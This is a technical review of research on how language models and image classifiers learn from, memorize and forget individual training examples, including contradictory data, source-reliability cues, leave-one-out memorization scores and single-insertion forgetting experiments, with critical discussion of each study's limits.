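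Suppose 40% of players find the best move in a position and the other 60% divide evenly among six different mistakes. A frequency-matching model at T = 1 plays the best move 40% of the time, as the players do. At T = 0.5 it plays the best move 73% of the time (0.4²/(0.4² + 6 × 0.1²)), and at still lower temperatures it nearly always does. If the other 60% all made the same mistake instead, the model would make that mistake 69% of the time at T = 0.5. Averaging therefore helps only if mistakes are varied enough that the best move is the most common, and if the software favours the most probable moves.

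### When the wrong answers follow a pattern

When errors all follow the same false rule, a model should prefer whichever answer is more frequent in the data. Krestnikov tested this on the smallest models, with 3.5 million weights. When 60% of the solutions in the data followed the false rule, the models assigned a higher probability to the false solution in 72% of pairs. When 80% did, the figure was 90%. Each problem had only one false solution, so pair accuracy was not biased by differing errors. A model that matched the frequencies exactly would have favoured the false solution in every pair in both cases, because 60% is already a majority. The models' probabilities evidently varied from problem to problem around the overall frequency.

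Errors can also follow a pattern without being the same. Larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion weights, trained on problems for which the generator could write about 17 different wrong answers. In one version of the data, the generator picked the wrong answer at random. In another, the last digit of one number in the problem determined the wrong answer through a fixed table of ten offsets, which a model could learn. Krestnikov scored the models trained on each version against the same full list of wrong answers, on problems not seen in training.

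Across five model sizes, the correct answer received 54.5–56.8% of the probability when the error was random, 49.3–50.7% when the errors followed one coherent rule, and 43.1–44.7% when the model could learn which error to expect. In another version, a deterministic formula that no model learned produced the error from all the numbers in the problem. The correct answer then received 53.2–56.1%, about the same as with random errors. Its share of the probability therefore depended on whether the model could predict the error.

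At 474 million weights, the correct answer still held 65.1% of the probability when compared with only the error that the table selected. Its share fell below 50% when the other listed errors were included. These results don't show that the larger models preferred the predictable errors. The models may have been less sure of the correct answer, and Krestnikov cannot separate the two explanations because the datasets did not contain the same problems. Most results above a billion weights also rest on two seeds.

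The first version of the preprint made stronger claims, proposing that training favours truth because a true system is easier to compress than a collection of errors. One experiment that seemed to support this divided the errors among several false rules. Pair accuracy rose from 47% with one false rule to 79% with two, but the summed share was almost unchanged, at 47.9% and 47.8%, so the increase came entirely from the scattering of errors. In another experiment, a single false rule used a table of 1, 4, 16 or 64 constants. As the table grew, the correct answer's share against the one error in the data rose from 55.6% to 71.8%, but its summed share did not rise.

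Krestnikov therefore withdrew three claims: that the preference for correct answers grows with the complexity of the false system, that coherent errors pull the correct answer below chance, and that the advantage exists at every model size. The title still refers to compression, an interpretation that no experiment in the preprint confirms. One exception also remains unexplained. The rule with a single constant was perfectly consistent, yet the correct answer still scored 55.6–63.0% against it.

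A smaller test used Wikipedia paragraphs. In half of them, names were swapped by one fixed scheme, such as Japan for France throughout. The models favoured the original paragraph in 45.9–48.7% of pairs, so the correct version had no advantage here either. Nothing in these experiments suggests that training filters out a consistent falsehood that is as common as the truth, although Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models.

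### Style and source

In Krestnikov's data, correct and wrong solutions differ only in their mathematics. On the web, a false date may be more likely to appear in a careless forum post than in a newspaper. A model could in principle learn that connection between source and accuracy and apply it to new claims.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, looked for such an effect with biographies of 1,000 fictional people. Each person had two conflicting sets of facts, including a birth date, a university and an employer. One set appeared in five texts in one style, such as a newspaper report, and the other in five texts in a different style, such as a novel. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, on these texts and counted how often it assigned a higher probability to a statement from the first set than to the matching statement from the second.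 If style had no effect, this would happen about 50% of the time.

Models favored facts from newspaper-style texts over facts from novel-style texts in 63.9% of comparisons, and over facts from social media in 60.7%. They showed almost no preference between newspapers and scientific reports (50.3%). They favored facts from correctly spelled texts over those from misspelled ones in 59.5% of comparisons, though the rate ranged from 74.5% for birth dates to 48.1% for university subjects. The preference for newspaper facts over novel facts remained when the test statements imitated a novel, so it does not come simply from a match in style between the test and the training text. In another family of models, the preference for newspapers grew with model size.

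Li and colleagues suspected that models favour a style when texts in that style tend to agree with the rest of the data. To test this, they put made-up newspaper names at the start of the texts. For some people, extra texts with no named source agreed with one group of newspapers more often than with the other. The model then also favoured that group's facts about other people, for whom the data contained only one text from each group. It learned the same kind of distinction when the only cue was whether a volume number was above or below 1,000. When the researchers put the newspaper names at the end of each biography, too late to influence the prediction of the facts, the model's internal representations did not separate the two groups.

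The preference for newspapers disappeared when extra fine-tuning texts supported the newspaper and novel versions equally often, and it reversed when they supported the novel version nine times as often. This is good evidence that agreement with other texts can produce such preferences, but Li and colleagues fine-tuned on synthetic biographies and did not run a pretraining experiment to show that the original preference arose this way.

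Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a model can also learn to learn more from some sources than from others. They fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion weights on statements that gave famous people random aliases, along with questions and answers about those aliases. Each statement started with one of two tags that had no meaning of their own. Statements with the "reliable" tag always fitted the answers, and statements with the "unreliable" tag never did. For example, if a statement with the reliable tag said that xyz was Cleopatra, the answer to what xyz did was "Queen".

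A second round of fine-tuning contained statements about new aliases but no questions. A third of them had the reliable tag, a third the unreliable one, and a third a new tag. Nothing in this round rewarded the model for treating the tags differently, and its training loss was practically the same for all three. Yet the model later answered questions about the new aliases better when the statements about them had the reliable tag than when they had the unreliable one. The difference was small but consistent over 20 seeds. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training had changed how much the model learned from later examples.

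Gradients partly explain this. After the first round, the gradients from statements with the reliable tag were closer in direction to those from the matching questions than the gradients from statements with the unreliable tag were. A training step on a statement with the reliable tag therefore also improves the answers to those questions. The effect weakened as batches grew and nearly disappeared when each step used all the data, which fits theories that small batches help align gradients. Larger batches also made the model worse overall, so this evidence is not conclusive.

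The model did not seem to retrieve the tag when it answered. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's activations, to identify which tag had introduced an alias when the model was given a question about that alias. The probe did no better than guessing with the usual word order, but it succeeded when the alias came before the tag in the training statements. A source's reliability can therefore affect how strongly a model learns a claim even when this kind of probe can't find a record of the source.

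These experiments used artificial data, and one result does not fit the simple account. When the researchers asked the model directly who was behind an alias, it did better on aliases introduced with the previously unseen tag than on those introduced with the reliable tag. They could not explain this. When they combined both rounds of training into one, the model did better on aliases with the reliable tag.

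### How a model can lose a rule

A model can also stop using a distinction it has learned. Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, trained models with 11.5 million weights on web text and tested them on sentence beginnings such as "Sue cried because". The next pronoun should be "she", but "he" is more common in the data overall. In one run, the model chose "she" on 94% of such test items by step 925, and on almost none by step 3,500. The proportion of the data that supported the rule had not changed, and the model's shift was not visible in the overall loss curve.

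The model still completed "Tom cried because" correctly, so it had not lost the ability to complete such sentences. Li and Sreedhar describe the loss as displacement, in which a growing general preference for "he" becomes stronger than the rule about names. They found that the difference between the log-probabilities of "she" and "he" crossed zero within 100 steps of the collapse. At the same time, the name's gender became harder to read from the model's activations.

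In theory, a model that can tell Sue from Tom reaches the lowest loss by making separate predictions for each name. Here the model stopped separating them and based its predictions on the combined frequency over both kinds of sentence. The relevant "share of the training data" can therefore change during training, even when the data stay the same.

The rule survived in all nine runs on a corpus of simple stories, where it had far more support. The two corpora differ in many other ways, so Li and Sreedhar also trained models on edited versions of the stories. Replacing every "she" that followed a girl's name eliminated the rule in all three runs, but replacing 44% of them, enough to make the two pronouns equally common, did not.

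They did the same with the rule that "an" precedes a vowel. In the original stories, the right form was 23 times as common as the wrong one, and the models' accuracy was 0.96. Accuracy fell to 0.67 when the two forms were about equally common, and to 0.49 when the wrong form was twice as common. It reached zero when "an" never occurred before vowels. As with Krestnikov's coherent errors, the models did not switch all at once when the majority changed.

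Adding evidence did not have the opposite effect. Li and Sreedhar trained models on web text with extra sentences in which "she" followed a girl's name, at up to three times the density of support found in the stories. No run that passed the controls produced a model that kept the pronoun rule to the end of training, even when all the extra sentences came early. But Li and Sreedhar deliberately used different names in the extra sentences and the test, so a model could have learned the added names without extending the rule to others. The failure shows that many supporting sentences aren't enough if they cover too little of what is being tested.

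In Pythia, a public family of language models, the pronoun rule also appeared early and then collapsed in the smallest models, but it did not collapse in those with 410 million weights or more. Li and Sreedhar edited training data only for their 11.5-million-weight models. They recorded 42 predictions before seeing the relevant results. Of these, 22 came true, 12 failed, and 8 could not be counted because a control had failed. The failed predictions included those about the exact frequency at which a rule survives.

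### Overwriting facts a model already knows

Contradictions can also arise between stages of training, when fine-tuning data disagree with what a model learned in pretraining. Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) tested this on a small scale in an appendix to *Rote Learning Considered Useful*. They took 400 facts for each of five relations, such as capitals and authors, and replaced each correct answer with a false one, so that, for example, the capital of Germany became Paris. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on the false versions and tested it with ten differently worded prompts per relation.

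Before fine-tuning, the model knew 30.0% of the original facts. For these known facts, the results afterwards were:

- 37.2% produced both the correct and the false answer.
- 29.1% produced only the false answer.
- 21.4% produced neither.
- 12.2% produced only the correct answer.

The model gave the false answer for 55.6% of the facts it had not known before, neither answer for 37.2%, and the correct answer for 7.1%, even though the fine-tuning data contradicted it.

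The model could still produce the correct answer for about half of the known facts, and for most of these it also produced the false one, so the false answer had not simply replaced the correct one. Measuring a single probability for each fact, from one prompt, would not show this.

The appendix doesn't show how much of the change came from the contradictions. In a separate test, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on fictional facts that contradicted nothing it knew. Its accuracy on real facts about similar relations still changed from 10% to between 5% and 20%, depending on the learning rate.

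## Retraining with and without a single example

The experiments described so far changed large parts of the training data at once. The direct way to test whether one example leaves a counterfactual trace is to train one model with it and another without it, then compare how they behave. This test requires no theory of how networks store what they learn, but it needs enough repetitions to separate the example's effect from random variation between training runs.

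### The memorization score

For an image classifier, the simplest behaviour to compare is whether the network gives a training image the label it has in the data. The memorization score that Feldman and Zhang measured is the leave-one-out effect of image i on the network's own answer for i:

mem(i) = P(network gives i its label after training on all the data) − P(network gives i its label after training on all the data except i)

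Both probabilities are taken over the randomness of training. A typical photograph of a bee scores close to 0, because a network trained without it would still recognize a bee. If someone had labelled the same photograph "wolf", the score would be close to 1, because a network that fits all its training data would answer "wolf" and one trained without the photograph almost never would.

Estimating one image's score with a standard deviation of 0.1 takes roughly 100 training runs, so a dataset of 50,000 images would need about 5 million. Feldman and Zhang avoided this by training each network on a random 70% of the data. Each network counts as "with" for the images it received and "without" for the rest, so the same set of networks can be used to score every image. They trained 4,000 networks each for MNIST and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and 2,000 for ImageNet, a much larger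 photo collection. With 4,000 networks, about 2,800 include a given image and 1,200 don't, which keeps the standard error of its score below about 0.02. The estimate differs slightly from the definition because it measures the effect of adding an image to a random 70% of the data rather than to all of it.

About 32% of ImageNet's training images scored 0.3 or more. In CIFAR-100, 18,099 of the 50,000 training images scored above 0.25. High scores were rare only in MNIST, where the digits vary little and each class has many examples. The high-scoring images were a mix of unusual views, ambiguous pictures and mislabeled images. These networks fit nearly all of their training data, so the first probability is usually close to 1, and the score mostly reflects how badly a network trained on the other images predicts the label.

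A training image can also affect a model's answers on other images. Feldman and Zhang searched for pairs from the same class in which a memorized training image raised accuracy on a test image by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,015 such pairs among the roughly 5 million same-class pairs of training and test images in CIFAR-100. These pairs involved 888 test images, and 774 of those depended this strongly on only one training image, as Feldman's long-tail argument predicts. When the effect exceeded 40 points, the two images were nearly always near-duplicates or from the same series of photographs.

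Feldman and Zhang also tried a shortcut that was 720 times faster. They trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, kept everything except its last layer, and retrained only that layer on random subsets. This found 38 images with scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 with the slower method. The earlier layers had already learned from every image, so leaving an image out of the last layer's training removed little of its effect. Measuring the full effect of an image requires training the whole network without it.

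### Scores for documents

For language models, the counterpart is the share of a document's tokens that the model predicts correctly. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, compared this share between models trained with and without each document. For each of three text collections of about 2.1 million documents, they trained 400 models with 112 million weights, each on a random quarter of the collection.

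One study considered training two models whose data differed by one document, but found that the randomness of a single run hides the document's effect. Separate groups of about 100 models largely agreed on which documents scored highest. *TRAP* (2026) describes the version of the comparison that needs the least computation, with one model trained on each half of the data. The difference between the two models is correct on average, but a single pair gives a noisy result because it is affected by the randomness of both the split and the training.

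In the collection of news articles, 85% of documents never scored above 0.2. Unconventional text scored highest, such as a recipe (0.58) or an announcement entirely in capitals (0.65). Reports of specific events tended to score in the middle. Two articles about stock options, generated from the same template with different company names and figures, scored only 0.04 each. Some very hard documents also scored low, because the models could not predict them even after training on them. A low score can therefore mean that a document was easy, that other documents covered it, or that the models failed to learn it.

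Training on one document usually had almost no effect on a model's accuracy on another, but Zhang and colleagues could trace some exceptions. For example, a news agency's report on a book by the former Pope Benedict XVI raised accuracy on another website's almost identical version by 12 percentage points. The models went through their data 60 times, and scores grew with each additional pass. Models that see most of their text once or a few times should have lower scores, so these figures do not directly apply to them.

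### When chance outweighs the example

The high scores above are averages over hundreds or thousands of models. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, asked how stable the leave-one-out effect is from one training run to the next. For a training example j and a test example z, they define it as a change in loss:

τ(j, z) = loss on z after training without j − loss on z after training with j

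A positive τ means that training on j helped the model with z. Because τ depends on the random choices in both training runs, it has a distribution instead of one fixed value.

Nguyen and colleagues wanted to examine every possible pair of a training image and a test image, so they used very small datasets and a small network with two convolutional layers. One dataset had 150 MNIST training images of three digits and 900 test images, which gives 135,000 pairs. The other had 500 CIFAR-10 training images and 500 test images, which gives 250,000 pairs. They trained the network ten times on each full dataset and ten times on each version with one training image missing, and kept the weights from the last five epochs of every run. Each comparison therefore used 50 models trained with the image and 50 trained without it.

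The ten runs differed in one of two ways. Either each run had new starting weights, or all ten had the same starting weights and only the order and composition of the batches changed. For each pair, Nguyen and colleagues calculated a p-value, the probability of an average effect at least this far from zero if the true effect were zero. These are the means over all pairs:

| Training data | Starting weights vary | Only batch order varies |
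| --- | --- | --- |
| 150 MNIST images | 0.331 | 0.025 |
| 500 CIFAR-10 images | 0.692 | 0.487 |

By the usual standard, which requires a p-value below 0.05, only the MNIST result with fixed starting weights is significant on average. (An appendix gives 0.623 instead of 0.487 for the last cell, which does not change this.)

Nguyen and colleagues describe most of these effects as dominated by noise, meaning that the standard deviation of τ is larger than its average size. Suppose that removing an image raises the loss on some test image by 0.01 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05 across comparisons. The loss would then fall in about 42% of comparisons, so a single comparison would be very weak evidence of the image's effect. The average effect would still be real, but it would take about 400 independent comparisons to reduce the standard error to a quarter of that effect.

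The p-values are better read as a rough ranking than as exact probabilities. If no image had any effect, correct p-values would average 0.5, so an average of 0.692 shows that the test is not well calibrated. The test also compares each of the 50 models trained with an image to each of the 50 trained without it, and treats the 2,500 pairs as independent observations, although many of them share a training run.

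The column for varying starting weights shows whether an image matters to this kind of network in general, while the column for fixed starting weights shows whether it matters to networks that begin from one particular point. On MNIST, nearly every training image had a consistent effect when the starting weights were fixed, but many of those effects could not be distinguished from noise when the starting weights varied.

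In every experiment with these small networks, some pairs stood out from the noise, but their number varied. Nguyen and colleagues describe such pairs as rare overall and recommend trusting attributions only for them. When they fine-tuned a larger network, a vision transformer, on the same 150 MNIST images, stable pairs practically vanished, and the mean p-value rose from 0.025 to 0.786 even though only the batch order varied. They also trained the small network on all 60,000 MNIST images and tested 1,000 pairs with varying starting weights. The mean p-value was 0.761.

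This is compatible with the high scores that Feldman and Zhang found for a third of ImageNet. Their memorization score measures an image's effect on its own label, which should be its largest effect, while nearly all of the pairs here consist of two different images. When Feldman and Zhang measured effects on other images, they also found large effects in only a tiny fraction of pairs, and they needed thousands of networks to find them.

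### One row in one batch

Another way to deal with chance is to hold it fixed. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) trained pairs of language models identically except for one row of one batch. The models used GPT-2, an older design, with 124 million weights, and each was trained on about 2.5 billion tokens of web text. Each run had 9,536 steps, and each batch had 256 rows of 1,024 tokens.

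At step 200, when the learning rate had just reached its peak, Speck and Shepard replaced one row with a prepared text that contained a 194-token passage. There were three versions of the passage:

- A true account of Jimmie Nicol, who stood in for the Beatles' drummer in 1964 and whose full name occurs four times in the training data.
- A false account of Gizmo Harrington, an invented Beatles pianist who does not occur in the data at all.
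- A string of random characters.

The other 830 tokens of the row were the same in all three versions. A fourth run, the twin, kept its original row. Eight seeds for each of the four conditions made 32 runs of almost ten hours each. For any one seed, all four runs had the same weights, down to the last bit, until the replacement, so every later difference between them came from the replaced row.

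To measure what a model had learned from the passage itself, Speck and Shepard compared the Nicol and Harrington runs, which differed only in the 194 tokens. A single exposure left a small but clear trace. Fifty steps after the replacement, the loss on the Harrington passage was 0.039 nats lower in the models that had received it, and the loss on the Nicol passage was 0.044 nats lower in the models that had received that one. These differences correspond to about 4% more probability per token, and they appeared in all eight seeds for both passages.

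By the end of training, the differences were 0.010 and −0.009 nats, neither distinguishable from zero. This is stronger evidence of forgetting for Harrington than for Nicol. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a final difference of 0.025 nats for Harrington, so it would probably have detected an effect that had stayed at 0.039. For Nicol, the same threshold was 0.079 nats, so the original effect of 0.044 could have persisted in full without being detected. The experiment could also have missed a smaller remaining effect of either passage. Speck and Shepard added these measurements after seeing the main results.

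Comparing the models with their twins would have been misleading here. At the end of training, one group of models differed from its twins by 0.052 nats on a passage it had never received. No passage produced as large a difference in the models that had received it. Speck and Shepard attribute this to a drift shared by all the runs with a replaced row.

### Far apart in weights, close in behaviour

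Replacing one row out of more than two million moved a model's final weights 44.1% as far, on average, as changing the seed did. The straight-line distance between the final weights of a model with a replaced row and those of its twin averaged 235, compared with 533 between twins with different seeds.

The functional difference was much smaller. One measure of it is the loss barrier. Speck and Shepard mixed the weights of two finished models in different proportions and measured each mixture's loss on new text. The barrier is the largest amount by which a mixture's loss exceeds the level expected from the two models. It was 4.93 nats between models with different seeds, because averaging their weights destroys most of what either has learned. It was 0.148 nats, or 3.0% of that, between a model with a replaced row and its twin.

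The contrast between a large displacement and a small barrier is clear, but the factor of 15 between the two percentages is imprecise. Two networks can compute nearly the same function with their internal units in a different order, so the distance between seeds overstates how much they really differ. Correcting for this would raise the 44.1%. The barrier between seeds is also already high in the range that the loss can reach, whereas distance has no such ceiling.

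The timing suggests that the displacement is not a lasting record of the passage. In the Harrington runs, the distance from the twin was 1.4 at step 249, when the models predicted the passage measurably better. It was 220 at step 5,049 and 237 at the end, when no such advantage was detectable. The displacement was also almost the same for all three passages, even though one was random characters and another was a paragraph about the Beatles. Their average distances were within 2% of each other at every checkpoint.

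Speck and Shepard conclude that the displacement does not record what the row contained. Their distances do not fully establish this, because two displacements of equal length can point in different directions, and they did not test whether someone could identify the passage from the direction. Their experiment also cannot show by itself that any small change would have had the same result, because all three versions shared most of the row and no run received a tiny random change to its weights in place of new text.

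Other experiments make that likely. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, copied a partly trained network, slightly changed the weights of one copy, and trained both copies on the same data in the same order. Changing a single weight early in training was enough to make the networks diverge, with a clear loss barrier between them at the end. This sensitivity declined quickly as training went on. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) reports the same for an early change of size 10⁻⁷. A random change to one weight carries no information from the data, so the divergence must come from training amplifying small differences.

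The models that Speck and Shepard trained show signs of this amplification. Ten steps after the replacement, the difference in training loss between a model and its twin had shrunk to less than a tenth of its initial size. It then grew more than a hundredfold, reaching about 0.01 nats near step 300, and declined slowly for the rest of training, along nearly the same curve for all three passages.

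So a large change in the weights is poor evidence that an example affected what a model does. For the same reason, measuring how far the weights moved would be a poor way to verify that a person's data had been deleted.

### Near-duplicates and groups

Even with unlimited computing power, removing one example at a time would miss some effects. In the Skerra example, removing the harbour master's blog changes nothing while the 400 copies remain, but removing all 401 pages would eliminate what the model learned from them.

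*Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* reports an experiment that fine-tuned 1,000 copies of a model with 1.3 billion weights, each on a random half of 1,500 question-answer pairs. Of these pairs, 1,000 were unique. The other 500 were deliberate near-duplicates, made from 100 questions with five versions of the answer each: the original and four in which one random token had been replaced.

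Training on a record lowered the model's loss on it by an average of 1.41 if the record was unique, but only 0.50 if it had near-duplicates. The models reproduced the duplicated answers far better, even though the loss reduction alone would suggest they had memorized them less. On a scale of text overlap from 0 to 1, their answers scored 0.36 for records with near-duplicates and 0.07 for unique ones. When asked where the name "Chilean sea bass" came from, one model repeated most of the original answer almost word for word, including two rejected names for the fish, but got the inventor's name and the date wrong.

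The missing effect turned up in the near-duplicates. A unique record typically had nine times as much influence on itself as the next most influential record did. With near-duplicates, that ratio was 1.3. This pattern also revealed accidental duplicates in CIFAR-10. For one photograph, the researchers estimated an influence of 0.6680 for the photograph itself and 0.6681 for another that looked almost the same.

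Random subsets make the effect of a record with near-duplicates easier to detect than a strict leave-one-out test would. If each record has a 50% chance of being included, all four near-duplicates of a record are missing from one model in 16. If any single version taught the model everything the others could, a record's own effect would appear only in those models and would be about 6% of its normal size. The measured effect was 35% of the effect for unique records, so the versions were only partly interchangeable. In the news articles that Zhang and colleagues studied, scores likewise tended to fall as the number of near-duplicates rose, with a correlation of −0.39 among the roughly 38,000 articles that had any.

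Groups can also matter when their members are not redundant. Suppose a model exactly matches the frequencies in its training data, which has 70,000 examples of answer A and 30,000 of answer B. Removing one A has an effect too small to detect. Removing 10,000 A's lowers the probability of A from 0.70 to 0.67, which is easy to measure and close to 10,000 times the effect of removing one. The individual effects roughly add up here, whereas with duplicates the effect of removing the group is much larger than the sum of the effects of removing each member alone.

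Feldman and Zhang trained 100 new networks on CIFAR-100 without any of the training images in the 1,015 strong pairs. Accuracy on the whole test set fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. Almost all of that loss came from the 888 test images in those pairs, where accuracy fell from 72.1% to 45.4%. Most of these test images depended strongly on a single training image, so the group's effect can be divided among its members. When copies are interchangeable, retraining can show that the group mattered, but it gives no reason to credit one copy over another.

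## Inserting text during training and measuring how long it lasts

Retraining without an example shows whether it mattered by the end of training, but not when its effect appeared or how quickly it faded. To follow the effect over time, researchers insert invented text into the training data at a known step, then track the probability the model assigns to that text as training continues. The model cannot have learned the invented text anywhere else, although it may be able to guess parts of it.

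Ideally, researchers compare the model with one from an otherwise identical run that lacks the insertion, as Speck and Shepard did. Comparing the model with its own state just before the insertion takes less compute, but makes it harder to separate the effect of the inserted text from that of everything else the model has trained on since.

### A jump after each exposure

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, used the baseline that takes less computation. They worked with OLMo, a language model whose developers publish its training data in order and its checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). They resumed training from several checkpoints of models with 1 billion or 7 billion weights, and replaced part of some batches with passages about fictional things. One passage describes the fortieth government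 of Mars and its prime minister, Zorgon.

The experiment used 120 passages in three groups of 40. The model received the first group ten times with identical wording, at intervals of 100 steps. It received the second group equally often but in a new paraphrase each time, and the third group only once. Ordinary training then continued, for a total of 2,500 steps.

Chang and colleagues wrote 15 test sentences for each passage and measured the log-probability of each sentence's last few words. Five sentences came straight from the passage and tested memorization. Five were paraphrases with the same ending, and five required the model to combine information from different parts of the passage.

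The log-probability rose within a few steps of each exposure and then fell until the next one. It rose most for the copied sentences and least for those that combined information. When the model received a new paraphrase each time, it did almost as well on paraphrased test sentences as on copied ones. Repeating identical text produced larger jumps on all three kinds of sentence, but also larger drops afterwards. By step 2,000, repetition and paraphrasing had produced about the same gain.

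The larger model gained more from each exposure than the smaller one. But a checkpoint pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more per exposure than one pretrained on about 170 billion.

### One forgetting curve in numbers

To compare rates of forgetting, Chang and colleagues calculated the share of the gain that remained:

R = (log-probability now − log-probability before the first exposure) / (peak log-probability after the last exposure − log-probability before the first exposure)

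R is 1 at the peak and 0 when the whole gain has disappeared. Plotted against the logarithm of time, it fell along a roughly straight line, which can be written as

R(t) = a × log₁₀(τ / t)

Here t is the time since the peak, τ is the time at which R reaches zero, and a is how much R falls each time t increases tenfold. Chang and colleagues call this a power law, but a power law would be a straight line only if both axes were logarithmic, and it would never reach zero.

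For the 7-billion-weight model at 500 billion tokens, with identical repetition and copied test sentences, a was 0.25 and τ was 10^11.02 tokens, or about 105 billion. (The paper does not state the base of the logarithm, but with natural logarithms τ would be about 61,000 tokens, less than a single batch.) Each batch had about 4.2 million tokens, so τ corresponds to about 25,000 steps. The fitted line then gives these values:

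| Steps since the peak | Share of the gain remaining |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 85% |
| 100 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 35% |
| 1,500 | 31% |
| 25,000 | 0% |

The model loses as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000, so forgetting slows down. In the earlier one-parameter rule, by contrast, an example loses the same fraction of its remaining weight at every step. The last row of the table is an extrapolation, because the measurements stopped after about 1,500 steps. The line may well flatten before it reaches zero, which would make some of the gain permanent.

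Chang and colleagues conclude that models forget duplicated text faster than paraphrased text, but their numbers support this only weakly. For the model in the table, a was 0.21 with paraphrases and 0.25 with duplicates, which leaves 33% and 31% of the gain after 1,500 steps. The 1-billion-weight model at the same stage forgot paraphrased passages slightly faster than duplicated ones (0.26 against 0.24). The two groups may have ended up close together mostly because both gains shrank to about a third of their size, which shrinks the difference between them by the same proportion.

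They also found that forgetting was faster with smaller batches. Cutting the batch from 2,048 rows to 128 reduced the estimated τ by a factor of 37 measured in tokens, but only about 2.3 measured in steps, because each step then covered a sixteenth as much text.

Chang and colleagues hypothesize from these curves that a model never learns a rare fact that returns only at intervals longer than τ, however long it trains, because each gain disappears before the next exposure. They call the longest interval at which the model can still learn the fact the learnability threshold.

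The curve suggests a gradual limit. Suppose the gains from separate exposures add up and each fades as in the table. Measured just before the next exposure, the lasting gain would eventually be about 27 times that of a single exposure for a fact that returns every 100 steps, and 0.86 times for one that returns every 2,500 steps. The first fact is 25 times as frequent and has about 31 times the gain, so the model would again keep something close to a frequency count. This calculation ignores that gains shrink as a probability approaches 1, and it applies a curve measured after ten exposures to each exposure separately.

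### Sequences that seem to come back

The curves above are averages over many test sentences, and an average can fall while a few sequences remain almost intact. *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models* (Duan, Khona and colleagues, 2025) looked for such sequences among texts that a model had been trained on only once. The study used published checkpoints of Pythia-1B and Amber-7B, which have about 1 billion and 7 billion weights. It therefore inserted no text and relied on the recorded order of the training data.

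They gave the model 32 tokens from a training sequence, let it generate the next 64 with greedy decoding, and counted how many tokens they would have to insert, delete or replace to turn its output into the original. In their main test of recovery, they counted a sequence as memorized if this distance was below 10 and as not memorized if it was above 50. They kept only sequences that a standard compression program could not shrink below 80% of their original length, which excluded simple patterns such as lists of numbers.

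For Pythia, Duan and colleagues compared checkpoints from step 10,000 to step 43,000. Distances for individual sequences went up and down, but the average showed no trend. By step 19,000, the model could reproduce almost word for word some sequences that it could not reproduce at step 10,000, apparently without seeing them again. Duan and colleagues call these latent memories. They say there were "many" but give no percentage, and they note that the vast majority of sequences were not memorized at either of the first two checkpoints compared. The flat average is therefore weak evidence about the few sequences that were memorized. It also misses any forgetting before step 10,000, and forgetting is fastest soon after an exposure.

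Duan and colleagues also tested whether the latent memories were already in the weights at step 10,000. They made 200 copies of the model, added a little random noise to every weight of each copy, and kept the best of the 200 continuations. This recovered latent sequences about as well as the later training had. It did not recover sequences that the model had seen but never memorized, or had not yet seen. Sampling 200 continuations from the unchanged model did not recover the latent sequences. These sequences already had a much lower loss, so their probability was a better guide to what the weights stored than whether the model could recite them.

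This is good evidence that the model at step 10,000 was already close to producing these texts, but not that it had learned them from a single example, because near-duplicates could explain the same results. Duan and colleagues used deduplicated data and, in an additional check, removed sequences that shared a run of 30 or more tokens with another training example. But a copy with two of its 64 tokens changed, one about a third of the way through and one about two thirds, would share no run longer than 21 tokens with the original, so it would pass the filter. A model that had learned the copy would still be within the distance of 10 that counts as memorized.

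One of their published examples suggests this. It is an automated message from a chat channel about the Ubuntu operating system, telling a Spanish speaker where to find help. At step 10,000 the model's continuation was close to the training text. By step 19,000 it included an instruction, absent from the training text, to type a particular command. The model had probably learned this instruction from other versions of the same message. Another example is a blog's disclaimer advising readers to check product claims with the manufacturer, a kind of text that many sites copy with small changes.

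The comparison groups do not show whether a single exposure explains the result, because Duan and colleagues chose the latent sequences for being reproducible later and did not apply that condition to the other groups. A better control would be sequences that the model had never seen but could complete at a later checkpoint. If noise recovered those equally well, the result could be explained without the exposure. Retraining without the sequence would be an even more direct test.

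### Ten experiments in one training run

An insertion experiment with a full comparison run takes a lot of compute, because it normally requires training a language model from scratch for each question. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, reduced the compute per experiment by running ten experiments in the same training run. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on 210 billion tokens, and the experiments changed 1.8% of the tokens. The comparison model had the same starting weights and the same batches apart from these changes.

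The two models were almost equally good overall, with losses of 2.6100 and 2.6088 on new text. The experiments could still have affected one another, so Bordt and Pawelczyk briefly trained an intermediate checkpoint on the data from one experiment at a time and measured the outcomes of all the others. They found no significant interactions, although this test did not suit the verbatim memorization experiment.

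One experiment inserted questions from standard tests with their answers. At the end of training, the model had an advantage of about one percentage point on questions it had seen four times and 19 points on questions it had seen 144 times. It had forgotten a substantial part of what it had gained from these questions earlier in the run.

In another experiment, Bordt and Pawelczyk added a set of invented facts to the training data. Every 1,000 steps, a program measured the probability the model assigned to them and adjusted how often they appeared in later data. The probability stayed near its planned path and ended at 0.05, against a target of 0.08. At that point, the model answered 25% of questions about the facts correctly. A steady supply of examples can therefore offset forgetting, but the probability of a fact can rise long before the model answers questions about it reliably.

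Whether a text that appeared only once left a detectable trace depended on how distinctive it was. Loss-based tests found no sign that the model had seen ordinary texts. But Bordt and Pawelczyk had also watermarked some training texts by adding random noise to the numbers that represent their tokens. By comparing this noise with the finished model's gradients, they could tell watermarked training data from other data better than chance, and more easily if the model had seen it late in training. This test requires the exact noise, so whoever added the noise can use the test to confirm a trace, but it cannot find the source of an unmarked text.

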